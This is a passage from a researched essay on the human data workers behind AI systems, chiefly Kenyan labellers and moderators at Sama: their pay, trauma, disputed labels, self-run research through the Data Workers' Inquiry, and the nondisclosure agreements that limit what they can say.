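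Finding the cause would require observing how the client uses the labels. *Pixels and Weights* (Engdahl, 2025) is an ethnography of computer vision labs that covers both how datasets are built and how models are developed. Research of this kind could uncover decisions that studying the workers or the finished model would miss. In the Brazilian case, an engineer might decide that "Other" was too mixed to be useful and delete every picture in it. The freelancer's label would then affect the model by removing the woman's picture from its training data.

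## Kenyan workers who labelled harmful text for OpenAI

Most of the evidence about the Kenyans who helped build ChatGPT's safety filter comes from journalists and the workers themselves. Billy Perrigo of TIME published the main investigation in January 2023. He interviewed four workers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods, and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. Others on the project have spoken under their own names, chiefly Richard Mathenge, who led a team, and Mophat Okinyi, who checked its labels. Both later took up research and union organising.

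### The contracts and how they ended

In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs data workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. In November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages of text to Sama in Nairobi. About three dozen workers there formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were agents, who read and labelled the passages and earned commission for accuracy and speed. Quality analysts checked their work.

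In February 2022 Sama also began a pilot project to collect violent and sexual images for OpenAI. According to a billing document seen by TIME, Sama delivered 1,400 images, some of them under OpenAI's code for child sexual abuse. Sama said that OpenAI mentioned illegal categories only after the work had started, that its East Africa team objected right away, and that the company then cancelled all its OpenAI projects. OpenAI said it had never wanted images in that category, blamed a miscommunication, and said it had not opened the images.

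If Sama's account is right, an objection from a vendor's staff ended a client's project, whereas the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia seldom got a client to change even a category. But four employees said managers told them the project ended because of TIME's exposé, published on 14 February, of how Sama treated its Facebook moderators. Both reasons may have contributed.

The labellers had not asked Sama to stop the work. One recalled that when managers said the company didn't want to expose them to such content again, the labellers replied that the work was "a way to provide for our families". Workers could evidently find the passages vile and still want to keep labelling them. Most were moved to lower-paid projects, and the others lost their jobs.

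### Labels for a filter

OpenAI confirmed that the Kenyan workers contributed to ChatGPT's filter, and said their work also helped remove toxic text from its training data. Markov and colleagues describe OpenAI's filter without naming any vendor, so their description may not match Sama's project exactly.

The way Markov and colleagues chose passages helps explain why such work is so unpleasant. When they picked passages at random from users' traffic, only 3.4% belonged in an unwanted category. When they used an early version of the filter to find passages that it scored as probably harmful or was most uncertain about, the share rose to about 40%. At that rate, somebody labelling 200 passages a day would read about 80 harmful ones instead of about seven. She would also see far more borderline cases, because the filter's most uncertain passages were deliberately included.

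An unusual reading had little chance of surviving the checks. For each category, OpenAI's auditors took ten passages that annotators had labelled as unwanted and ten that the filter rated above 50%. They scored the annotators' labels with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose the auditor considers 12 of the 20 passages sexual. An annotator who agrees about all 20 scores 1. If she judges one of the 12 harmless, she has 11 hits and one miss, and her score falls to 22/23, or about 0.96. The researchers used low scores to decide which annotators to retrain. They also split the dataset in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to predict the labels in the other half. They flagged the passages where the prediction and the label differed, then audited a sample of them. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong by the auditors'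 standard, annotators relabelled all the flagged passages.

Labellers at Sama put each passage into a category, whereas raters who produce preference labels for RLHF choose the better of two chatbot answers. A labeller could apply a category correctly without sharing OpenAI's reasons for having it. Suppose workers labelled similar stories and 60% of their labels were "sexual violence". A filter trained on those labels would give such stories a score of about 0.6, so OpenAI would block them all if it set the threshold at 0.5 and none if it set it at 0.7. The workers could therefore influence where a category ended, but OpenAI chose the categories and decided what happened to the text inside them.

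A filter for sexual content, hate and violence would let through both answers about the cousin's loan in the earlier example. So a Kenyan labeller's views about what relatives owe each other could not have influenced ChatGPT through this project, though her views about when a story becomes abusive might have. Raters who compare chatbot answers have much more influence over the advice a model gives.

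A filter can still affect what later models learn if a company uses it to clean their training data. Markov and colleagues admit that theirs may rate a text as more hateful because it contains the word "gay". If a developer deleted texts on that basis, its next model would learn from fewer gay writers. The researchers trace the problem to social bias in text from the internet, so it isn't evidence that the annotators were homophobic. An early version of the filter also classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. The researchers reduced such errors by adding 69,000 artificial examples, so part of the filter's apparent morality came from the mix of texts in the dataset.

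### An ambiguous story

In early March 2022, a Sama employee was labelling erotic fiction about a comic-book character. The character clearly does not consent at the beginning but later appears to take part willingly. The employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether she should label the passage as sexual violence. TIME found her question in a document but found no reply. OpenAI declined to comment, and the employee did not respond to an interview request.

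Her question was partly about how to read the story and partly about morality. She might have reasoned that the opening describes an assault, whatever the character does later. She might even have thought the ending made the story worse, because it suggests that victims come to welcome being assaulted. A colleague could have treated the label as a summary of the whole passage and decided that the story was mainly erotic. To choose between these readings, they would need to know whether one violent scene is enough for the label, which the employee evidently couldn't tell from her instructions.

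TIME describes the worker as apparently confused by the character's ambiguous consent. She may have been, but she could also have had a firm opinion and asked the question to find out whether OpenAI shared it. Her accuracy score would have given her a reason to check before choosing a label. The document is good evidence that she noticed a gap in the instructions and wanted OpenAI to fill it. It doesn't show how she would have filled it herself, or which label she finally chose.

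The reply might have affected her more than it affected the filter. Markov and colleagues distinguish erotic content that depicts illegal acts from erotic content that does not, but count both as unwanted. Their filter gives one score for sexual content in general and a separate score only for sexual content involving minors. If Sama's project used the same scheme, her conclusion about consent would have been lost when the engineers merged the subcategories, unless she had also labelled the passage as violence, which had its own score.

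OpenAI may have had little reason to settle the point. On 17 February Sama's chief executive had told senior colleagues that Sama was winding down the OpenAI work, and it delivered its last labels in March. Still, this employee could ask the client's researchers a question, which the moderators in Manila generally couldn't do.

### Time and pay

The story also shows why the workload mattered, since a labeller who stopped after the first page would have missed the change in the character's behaviour. Three employees told TIME that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the figure was 70, and OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. In *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a report for the Guardian, Rowe (2023) gives Okinyi's figure as up to 700 passages a day.

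Passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 500, a person who reads 240 words a minute would need 8 hours and 41 minutes, almost the whole shift, just to read 250 of them. Reading 70 would take less than two and a half hours and leave plenty of time to think. At 700 a day, Okinyi would have had 46 seconds for each, enough to read about 185 words. He was a quality analyst, and analysts may well have handled more passages than agents did, so his figure and the agents' figures could all be accurate. But an analyst who skimmed could have missed a change halfway through a story and marked a careful agent's label as wrong.

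The two sides also disagree about pay. TIME calculated from payslips and interviews that agents earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, and up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. Analysts could earn up to $2. The legal minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52. Mathenge remembers being paid about $1 an hour, and sometimes less, according to TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*. Sama said it paid between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the most.

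The monthly figures are easier to reconcile than the hourly ones. Three employees said an agent's basic salary was 21,000 shillings ($170), plus about $70 for handling explicit material, for a total of nearly 30,000 shillings. That falls within the range of 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month that Sama gave in a statement to Quartz Africa, quoted by Condia. The gap in the hourly figures may come from different assumptions about hours, bonuses and seniority.

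OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. OpenAI told TheWrap it believed the contractors were getting this amount, but Sama said the rate also had to cover offices, benefits, analysts and team leaders. If OpenAI was mistaken about the labellers' wages, it may also have known little about how long they spent on each passage, and so about how much thought went into the labels.

Agents earned $1.32 an hour, and hitting every target raised that by 12 cents, or about 9%. The raise was a modest reward for agreeing with the analyst, but someone supporting a family on that pay would probably notice it.

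### What Mathenge and Okinyi remember

Mathenge joined Sama during the pandemic, when he and his team felt lucky to have work. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Checking on the Progress of Content Moderators in Africa*, he said that the feeling lasted about a week. In the second week of labelling, his team became detached and disturbed, and he began contacting them late at night to ask what they had read that day. Eventually he labelled some passages himself because he felt he should know what he was asking of them.

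Okinyi told TheWrap that the repeated exposure gave him insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. His wife saw him change and left him. He was glad that people all over the world used ChatGPT, but "making it safe destroyed my family", CMSWire quotes him as saying. A third worker, Kings Korodi, said passages about children troubled him most. He dreamed about them, woke up and prayed, according to The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions*.

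Mathenge and Okinyi both describe the purpose of the work as protection. Mathenge told Hendrix that the team's job was to become "gatekeepers" for the people who would later use ChatGPT. This belief could have affected the labels, because an annotator who thinks she is protecting strangers may label a doubtful passage harmful to be safe. If she instead pictured a teenager looking for sex education, she might worry more about blocking too much. OpenAI's categories did allow for medical and educational material.

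However, Mathenge may not have thought about the work in these terms at the time. IRL Podcast's *The Humans in the Machine* mentions that he realised only later that the project was for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released eight months after Sama delivered its last labels. He could hardly have foreseen that millions of people would chat with the system, so that purpose can't have guided his labels, although he may have known all along that he was helping to make some system safer.

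Mathenge also described how hard it was to object. He thought the vendors hired vulnerable young people who would struggle to say "I don't believe in this policy". When his team could not get counselling, he complained to managers and then went to a director's office. The directors thought him arrogant, he said, and Sama ended his contract. Sama disputes the general complaint about counselling, and told TIME that workers could see licensed therapists at any time, alone or in groups. All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said that sessions were rare and unhelpful.

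Whether workers could refuse a task matters for the labels as well as for their health. OpenAI said it had understood that anyone could opt out without a penalty. If they could, the people most disturbed by sexual violence would have been the most likely to opt out, and the remaining labels would have come from people who could tolerate it better. If workers couldn't afford to refuse, distressed people kept labelling. Their distress could have made the labels stricter or laxer, as distress could have for the Indian moderators.

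### What the testimony can establish

The workers' accounts are strong evidence that reading the text harmed them. Mathenge, Okinyi, Korodi and Perrigo's four anonymous interviewees all describe lasting distress, and Sama itself paid a monthly bonus for explicit content. But the sources are less independent than the number of articles suggests. Most of them name the same two men, either of whom could also be one of the anonymous interviewees. The many reports may therefore rest on the accounts of only a few of the three dozen workers.

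The testimony contains much less about moral judgment, largely because of what reporters asked. Hendrix asked Mathenge about working conditions and the daily workflow, and Mathenge didn't describe any disputed labels. Okinyi would be an ideal witness, since his job was to decide when an agent had labelled a passage wrongly, but reporters have mostly quoted him on his health and his marriage. They had good reasons, because the harm was serious and their readers didn't know about it. Anyone who wants to know how he distinguished erotic fiction from sexual violence would still have to ask him about particular passages, preferably while showing them to him.

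Some answers also depended on how the interviewer put the question. When Hendrix suggested that the work had involved giving ChatGPT adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to provoke a bad response, Mathenge replied, "Absolutely. Yes." But the contracts and the other workers' accounts describe people labelling passages of text, and ChatGPT had not yet been released. Mathenge may have been thinking of an earlier model or another task, or agreeing with a question he had understood loosely. His brief answer is weak evidence that Sama's workers tested a chatbot, and even weaker evidence that they judged its answers.

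Mathenge's evidence about authority is more useful because he can say from experience whether managers listened to complaints. If his dismissal happened as he says, team members who saw him lose his job for complaining about counselling might well have kept quiet when they disagreed with a definition of hate speech. This is an inference, since his complaints were about his team's welfare and not the labelling categories.

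### The petition and later demands

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi, Alex Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama, alleging exploitation and underpayment (Musau, 2023, *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*). They also asked for a law to regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work and protect the people who do it.

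Condia quotes the petitioners' complaint that their temporary contracts "did not describe sufficiently the nature of the job". But Markov and colleagues write that counsellors vetted all of OpenAI's annotators, who learned of the risks before they agreed to take part. Both statements could be true if somebody explained the risks aloud but left them out of the contract. Petitioners write to persuade, so they emphasise the worst material and what the companies failed to do. Their petition is therefore a poor source on the routine decisions that filled most of a shift.

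OpenAI acknowledged "challenging work" in its response to the petition, according to ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*. Sama told The Standard that it had left content moderation in March 2023 and "did not complete its pilot project with OpenAI". OpenAI had already confirmed, however, that Sama's workers contributed to the filter in ChatGPT.

Besides looking into pay, members of parliament could have used an inquiry to ask both companies for the labelling instructions, the notes on disputed passages and any answer to the employee's question about the story. The National Assembly does not appear to have published any findings by late 2026.

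Other Kenyan workers are still making similar demands, mostly about Facebook. In November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators*, 2026). Thirty former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). In September a French union and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on the outsourcing company Teleperformance over conditions at its Kenyan subsidiary (allAfrica, *Kenya*, 2026).

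Kenya's courts have shown some willingness to hear claims against foreign clients. In a case about hate speech in Ethiopia, the High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction over Meta because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed their case (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). The same reasoning might not apply to OpenAI, whose work at Sama had ended more than a year before the 2023 petition.

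The government has tried to move the law in the opposite direction. President William Ruto promised in December 2024 to protect Sama from lawsuits, according to 35 tech workers whose court petition the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summarised in September 2025. The workers wanted to stop the National Assembly from considering a bill that, as they read it, would make local outsourcing firms solely liable for workers' claims (The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown*). Under such a law, a labeller could sue her employer but not the client that wrote the categories. Her lawyers would then find it harder to make the client explain what the categories meant, or to find out whether it had answered her questions.

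## Research written by the workers themselves

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to research their own workplaces, and the workers, rather than reporters, choose the questions. Richard Mathenge and Mophat Okinyi joined the project. Between 2023 and 2025 it engaged 25 people from ten countries, who made 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films. Its organisers work at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research group, and at two academic institutions in Berlin.

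Milagros Miceli, who leads the project, had earlier observed the annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she recalls that she won awards for that research and built a career on the workers' stories, while their conditions stayed the same. She wanted workers to tell their own stories and to use the research to organise.

### From Marx's questionnaire to paid research

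In 1880 Karl Marx published 100 questions for French workers in *La Revue Socialiste*. He thought that only workers could describe their misfortunes with full knowledge, and that only they could remedy them. Answering the questions was supposed to make workers more politically aware as well as supply facts. Trotskyists and the Italian *operaismo* movement later took up the idea, and in 1999 a collective called Kolinko applied it to call centres. The project takes its name from this tradition. A workers' inquiry is research that workers design and carry out on their own workplace.

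In *Rethinking the Inquiry*, Salim Wagner (2025) describes how the organisers cut Marx's list to 20 open questions. They dropped his items on oil lamps and furnaces and added questions on mental health and management by algorithm. The new list didn't help much either. One worker pointed out that asking colleagues about their salaries made little sense, since they all earned roughly the same. The organisers then presented the list as a starting point and encouraged workers to write their own questions.

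Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, describe the procedure they arrived at. Recruits must be data workers who are already involved in organising at some level. The second condition is partly political and partly for safety, because people with organising experience are more likely to know how to handle the risks of speaking out. Each recruit works 50 to 70 hours over two to three months. (Data Workers' Inquiry's *Our Methodology* gives two to four months.) The pay is €35 an hour, the rate for an entry-level researcher in Germany. Recruits get training in research methods, an adviser from the organising team and a budget for paying interviewees. They choose the format, own the finished work and decide whether to put their names on it.

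Even 50 hours at this rate comes to €1,750, several months' wages for a moderator at Sama. The fee allows people without savings to do the research. It could also make them reluctant to disappoint the organisers, though the same is true of any researcher with a grant.

Miceli told an interviewer that workers know what to ask their colleagues and win their trust immediately (Dachwitz, in *The hidden workers behind AI tell their stories*). This ought to make them good at studying moral judgment. A former moderator knows how the hate speech rules divide up a post, and could ask a colleague which rule she applied and what nearly changed her mind. But workers have mostly asked about other things. Data Workers' Inquiry lists nine inquiries by Kenyan or Kenya-based workers, on subjects such as drug dependency, closed accounts and forming a union. None is mainly about how workers decide difficult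 cases, though three contain evidence about it.

### Two sides of a war in one team

Fasica Berhane Gebrekidan moderated Facebook posts at Sama from March 2021 until early 2023, when Meta ended its contract there and 260 moderators lost their jobs. *Content moderation* (Gebrekidan, 2024) draws on her own memories and on interviews and questionnaires with more than 15 former colleagues, identified by pseudonyms. Moderators had 50 seconds for each post, which would mean 576 posts in an eight-hour shift. They had to keep their accuracy at 90% or higher to earn a quarterly bonus of $100, a little over a tenth of their basic pay.

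The most useful part of her report concerns the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, which lasted from November 2020 to November 2022. Ethiopian and Eritrean troops and an Amhara militia fought Tigray's regional forces, and Facebook filled with footage of killings and calls for more. Sama already had 14 moderators who worked in Amharic, but it didn't hire its first eight Tigrinya speakers until March 2021. (Gebrekidan says this was a year into the war, but by her own dates it was four months.) Sama later hired more, and managed about 38 Amharic and Tigrinya moderators as a single "market". Colleagues reviewing posts about the war therefore came from communities on opposite sides of it.

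A team of experts in Dublin set policy, which a subject matter expert and a quality analyst passed on to the moderators. Every two weeks the moderators met to discuss posts they had disagreed about. OpenAI and the Sofia firm held similar meetings to make labels consistent. Gebrekidan writes that the sessions in Nairobi were "another war zone". She blames biases over the hate speech policies, and says that Sama's managers could not resolve some of the disagreements.

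She doesn't describe any of the disputed posts, so this example is invented. A man in Addis Ababa writes in Amharic, "The snakes are still in our neighbourhood. Everyone knows their doors." The policy forbids comparing an ethnic group to animals but allows harsh language about a political party. An Amharic-speaking moderator with a brother in the army thinks the snakes are agents of the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party whose leaders the government was hunting. A Tigrayan moderator with an aunt in Addis Ababa thinks they are Tigrayan families and that the second sentence tells people where to find them.

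Both moderators know the language and the rule. They disagree about what the man meant, which is a question of fact, but each has a personal reason to find one answer more believable. Even if they agreed that it was impossible to tell, they might disagree about whether it is worse to silence a man who was complaining about a party or to leave up a post that could get a family killed. This is a moral question, and a calibration session can't settle it by explaining the definition of hate speech again. The Dublin team could impose an answer, but unless its members knew the language and the city, they would depend on somebody in Nairobi to explain the post. That person would probably favour one of the two readings.

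The quality analyst's opinion would also matter. Suppose that 80 of the Tigrayan moderator's 576 posts involve disputes like this one, and that an analyst checks them all and disagrees with her every time. If the moderator follows her own reading and makes no other mistakes, she scores 86% and is on course to lose her bonus. To reach 90%, she has to adopt the analyst's reading on at least 23 of the 80. Gebrekidan writes that Meta also used the team's work to train its automatic moderation. The software would then have learned from whichever reading prevailed.

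Gebrekidan is not a neutral witness to these arguments. Writing as Berhane (2025), in *Mental Health In Content Moderation*, she counts herself among the Tigrayans displaced by the war. She may be right about who was biased, but readers would need to hear from the other side to judge. Her report quotes Anteneh Yegezu, from the Amharic team, on his pay, his training and how the images affected him, but not on the sessions.

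### Watching one's own country

Moderators who are familiar with a conflict are both more knowledgeable and more vulnerable. A Tigrayan can recognise a town or a coded insult that a Kenyan colleague would miss, but she may also recognise a relative. The Tigrayan moderators often didn't know whether their families were alive, because the war had cut off the region's phones and internet. Rahel Gebrekirkos, one of the first eight, called this period the darkest two years of her life.

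As in India, the work could dull a moderator's reactions or sharpen them. Lwam Kidanemariam coped by shutting down until she could no longer tell what she felt. Anteneh said the job had left him both more sensitive and desensitised.

A Tigrayan moderator might also have had a moral reason to leave a horrifying video up. Journalists and activists got footage out despite the blackout, while, in Gebrekidan's view, the world was ignoring the war. The moderators' job was to delete gruesome images before they spread. Some may have felt they were protecting viewers, and others that they were destroying evidence of crimes against their own people. Gebrekidan doesn't mention anyone who hesitated for this reason, but it would be surprising if nobody had.

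Miceli gave Dachwitz a related example from her earlier research, in which Syrian refugees labelled satellite images for surveillance drones and suspected that the images showed the region they had fled. She objects that the client was turning their misfortune into expertise. Unlike a Tigrayan who might save someone's life by correctly identifying a threat, the Syrians could have had a moral reason to do the job badly, because correctly identifying a building might help a drone operator find it. A quality check would have recorded any such refusal as an error.

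Moderators can also form strong impressions of countries that aren't their own. Akello Kaikara, whom Sama hired to review posts in Luganda, a Ugandan language, said that most of the killings he watched came from Nigeria, and that they had made him afraid of visiting unfamiliar places. A moderation queue is very unrepresentative of life in Nigeria. If he saw an unclear Nigerian video of men dragging someone from a car, he might be quicker than a Nigerian to assume it showed a murder.

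### Silence on the production floor

A Kenyan moderator whom Gebrekidan calls Ava Theodore said that Sama forbade talking to colleagues during production time and enforced the rule with cameras and patrolling supervisors. Unlike the annotators in the Indian centres, she would have had to decide alone about an unclear post, within 50 seconds. She might then have found out at the next fortnightly session that her colleagues disagreed.

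Gebrekidan's interviewees also describe a broader pressure to stay silent. Sama fired Daniel Motaung, a moderator who had tried to organise a strike. After TIME's 2022 exposé, it held a meeting where, they say, it warned everyone not to talk to the media. Some believed the company's counsellors were there to spy on them. These accounts are about pay and treatment, and the fortnightly sessions suggest moderators could argue more freely about posts than about their salaries. Even so, many were refugees or migrants whose right to stay in Kenya depended on the job, so they had good reason to choose their arguments carefully.

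Botlhokwa Ranta, a South African who joined Sama in June 2021, wrote about such migrants in *The Unknown Women of Content Moderation* (2024). This zine, a small illustrated magazine, tells her own story and those of seven other women. One of them, Nontokozo Dlamini, saw Sama threaten the colleagues who had supported Motaung. She had a new baby and decided to keep quiet.

Most of the zine is about motherhood, debt, illness and broken promises. Two of the women told Ranta that the same colleague had sexually assaulted them, and that they then had to work alongside him for months. They might well have kept this from a visitor introduced by the managers. Their disclosure is the best evidence in these inquiries for Miceli's claim that insiders hear more.

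Anne Ajayi said that the quality analyst on her Nigerian team mocked her body. She also believed that her tickets, the posts assigned to her, received unfair marks because of her appearance. These marks kept putting her on a "red list". She may have been mistaken, since people who dislike an assessor often think the marks are unfair, and nobody has reassessed her decisions. But if she was right, some of her recorded errors reflected a personal grudge, and researchers would misread them if they treated every correction as the client's view overriding the worker's.

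Two months after Ranta arrived in Nairobi, her sister died, and the posts she was reviewing became unbearable. She asked to move to another kind of content, but her supervisors refused because the team needed the hours. Her labels from those weeks might differ from her usual ones, and a dataset would not show why.

Precious Kalyegira, a Ugandan with a degree in psychology, found that hearing someone talk about suicide had not prepared her for watching one live. She couldn't step in, like the moderator in *The Cleaners* who had to leave a stream running. She noticed that colleagues were struggling with horrors specific to their home countries, which the mostly Kenyan counsellors did not understand. She applied to become a counsellor, but Sama turned her down.

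### Affection at five cents a message

Michael Geoffrey Asia trained for the air cargo business, couldn't find work in it and became a data labeller at Sama. The pay didn't cover his family's needs, so he found extra work online as a "chat moderator", chiefly for New Media Services. Despite the title, his job was to write romantic and sexual messages to customers under invented identities. Moderators who enforce rules can usually apply one they dislike without saying anything they believe to be false, but Asia's job required him to lie.

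*The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) draws on this experience and on interviews with seven colleagues. Asia usually played three to five characters, both men and women, gay and straight. Several workers shared each character, so he often had to continue a romance that a stranger had begun. The company paid five cents a message, so he needed to send 30 messages an hour to earn the $1.50 an hour that Sama's Facebook moderators received.

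Asia is a Christian who helped to run services at his church. His faith had taught him that love should be real and intimacy sacred, and that deception damages both the liar and the person deceived. He told a man he loved him while his own wife and children slept beside him in a single room in Mathare, a Nairobi slum. The rules did not let him refuse or skip a conversation, and a nondisclosure agreement kept him from explaining the job to his wife. A colleague who was also active in a ministry told him it was painful "how our morals and values are completely damaged in the name of work".

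When Max Breen, a moderator, left a blackface video up, he accurately recorded that it complied with MegaTech's policy, and he was free to disagree with the policy privately. Asia, by contrast, had to write "I love you" to someone who might believe it. He thought following the instruction was itself wrong, so he couldn't follow it and keep his disagreement to himself.

He had three objections. He thought it was wrong to take money from lonely people by deceiving them. He felt that he was betraying his wife. As a straight man, he was also revolted by having to play a willing woman when a man asked for sex. If the company had told its customers that the characters were fictional, it would have met the first objection but not the other two. A colleague with no qualms about sexual conversation could share the first objection and be puzzled by the other two.

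Asia came to suspect that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or lover. He also wondered whether customers already took him for one, since they sometimes asked if he was real. The company never told him. In his preface he nevertheless states that he was impersonating and training AI companions, and the project's website describes his essay as a story about users who think they are talking to a machine. The main text is more reliable, because he gives the reasons for his suspicion there and admits that he doesn't know.

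If Asia was right, his messages taught a model what a warm and engaging reply looks like, but nothing in them showed that he considered them lies. An annotator's disagreement can show up as an unusual label, but Asia's work required him to hide his, because a message that revealed his discomfort would have been a bad message.

The job may also have changed how clearly he saw the conflict. The platform periodically asked workers to prove that they were human. Once, he panicked and began to insist that he was a real woman, with periods and a dating history. If someone had interviewed him that evening, he might have said much less about honesty and faith than he does in the essay, which he wrote after leaving the job and talking it over with colleagues.

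### Academic research on the same workers

The disagreements that Gebrekidan mentions in passing are a central subject of a 2025 academic study of posts about the Tigray war. According to DAIR, the research team examined why experts disagree about what is harmful, how much they disagree, and how best to resolve their disagreements. The team, which included journalists, activists and former moderators, spent four months on an annotation exercise. They concluded that platforms had valued dominant languages and "superficial cultural awareness" over thorough knowledge of dialects, customs and social context, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Facebook's safety systems supported only two of Ethiopia's roughly 100 languages.

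This finding helps with part of the invented case. Someone who knew how people in that neighbourhood used "snakes" during the war could say with more confidence whom the man meant. The moderators would still have to decide how much risk to accept when the meaning remained unclear.

Academic studies could in principle check what the workers report, but some of the same people contribute to both kinds of research. Gebrekidan co-authored the 2025 study and contributed to *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which examines systemic causes of a mental health crisis among African moderators, beyond the disturbing posts themselves. Another co-author, Kauna Malgwi, is a former moderator and a clinical psychologist who has written her own inquiry. Their involvement probably made both studies better informed, but it also means that when the academic work agrees with the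 inquiries, the agreement is only partly independent.

Outside researchers have also often relied on workers' organisations to find participants. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers in December 2025 through a workers' collective's messaging channel. The ten questions covered demographics, working conditions, graphic content and links to large technology companies, so the survey would have revealed little about how respondents judge a difficult item. Other researchers have looked for evidence that doesn't depend on such networks, for example by using European data-protection law to audit moderators' working conditions.

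The Data Labelers Association, which represents Kenyan data workers, gives a similar account of conditions. Its founding president, Joan Kinyua, argues in an interview with the AI Now Institute that talk of "human capital" hides the people who do this work, and that technology companies excuse exploitation by treating the work as entry-level or temporary. If companies see it this way, they have little reason to ask labellers what they think of a guideline. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators* mentions the association and reports testimony that workers could lose money for missing their targets even when the content was complex and unclear. Annotators in India and Venezuela, who worked for different employers, gave similar accounts.

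The Kenyan sources, however, are closely connected. The Data Workers' Inquiry helped to organise the association's launch, and Asia thanks the association in his essay. Mathenge interviews Okinyi in *Data Workers Organizing*, a film about the African Content Moderators Union, and one of the project's organisers flew to Nairobi to help with the interviews. The accounts agree on low pay, trauma and retaliation, and there are too many to dismiss, but they shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

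### Who takes part and who edits

The recruitment rule favours people who think something is wrong with their workplace. A moderator who found the guidelines sensible and the pay acceptable would probably not have joined a union, and so could not have led an inquiry. The rule doesn't apply to the colleagues the researchers interview, but those colleagues volunteered, and many former Sama moderators were suing Sama and Meta at the time. The inquiries are therefore better evidence of how bad the job could be than of how a typical moderator felt about it, though this doesn't make the testimony false. We also can't tell from them how many moderators agreed with the rules they applied.

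Miceli and colleagues discuss several of these tensions. One of their researchers openly supported free-market policies and criticised socialism, which was awkward for a project with Marxist roots. The organisers asked themselves whether they had assumed that workers would share their politics. They have not settled how far the method should accommodate such views. The episode is encouraging for research on moral judgment because it suggests that selecting organised workers did not make their views completely uniform.

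The workers disagreed about what kind of workers they were. Some moderators in Kenya considered themselves tech workers, while moderators in Germany insisted that they were data workers because their decisions help to train AI. Labellers on online platforms distinguished themselves from moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. A moderator who doesn't think of her decisions as training data might have no reason to consider what a machine will learn from them.

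The organisers' most persistent doubts were about editing. Ranta had never attempted anything like the zine and struggled to turn her many interviews into a story. The organisers helped her structure it and, with her agreement, hired a copy editor. They also brought in a trauma therapist when the interviews began to retraumatise her, and Miceli wishes they had done so earlier. Miceli writes that every edit she suggested to a worker's draft felt like a small betrayal. But Salim Wagner reports that some of the first researchers wanted direction and were frustrated when the organisers insisted that they decide for themselves. In later inquiries the team offered concrete interview questions and guided the writing more closely.

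That help makes the finished works easier to read but harder to use as evidence of moral reasoning. When a published inquiry describes a moderator's guilt or calls a company hypocritical, readers can't be sure whether the interviewee, the researcher or an editor chose the word. The original interviews would be more informative, particularly if a researcher had asked two colleagues about the same post. A former Amharic moderator and a former Tigrinya moderator could still make that comparison using public posts from the war. Each would need to write down a decision and the reasons for it before they discussed the post, or the more forceful of the two might supply the reasons for both.

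## How secrecy limits what researchers can see

In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) obtained the nondisclosure agreements of two former Sama moderators. The agreements make any information about the company's operations confidential for five years after the job ends, so the two might be breaking their contracts if they told a researcher how they would judge a post about the war in Tigray. Sama can ask a court for an order against the worker as well as for money. A moderator who left in March 2023 on these terms would have to keep quiet about her work until March 2028.

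### What workers can't say and don't know

Some workers believe they can't discuss the job even at home. *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Silliman Bhattacharjee, 2025) quotes Onyango, a Kenyan who labelled data for Meta and OpenAI through a subcontractor and felt unable to tell his family anything about the work. The directors of *The Cleaners* told Fortmann that moderators in Manila were under the same restriction. AFP (2025) interviewed Fuentes, a data worker whose NDA stopped her from naming a former employer even though she said she had lost about $900 in unpaid wages.

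Workers may also fear more than the contract forbids, because they often can't check its terms. Sama did not give the two workers copies of their NDAs when it hired them. When one of them later asked for a copy, the first one provided lacked the page with clauses 4 to 11, which included the five-year term and the clause about court orders.

Job titles can also hide the work. Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, told one moderator that the job only involved translation and hired them as a "Swahili customer service representative". Sama gave another worker a description of duties that never used the words "content moderation" but required "high affinity and cultural awareness of political and social situations". Sama evidently wanted moderators to use their local knowledge, but didn't tell them what for. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply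 Chain in Africa* that some outsourcing companies describe all their work as call-centre services. A researcher who looked for moderators by job title would miss many of them.

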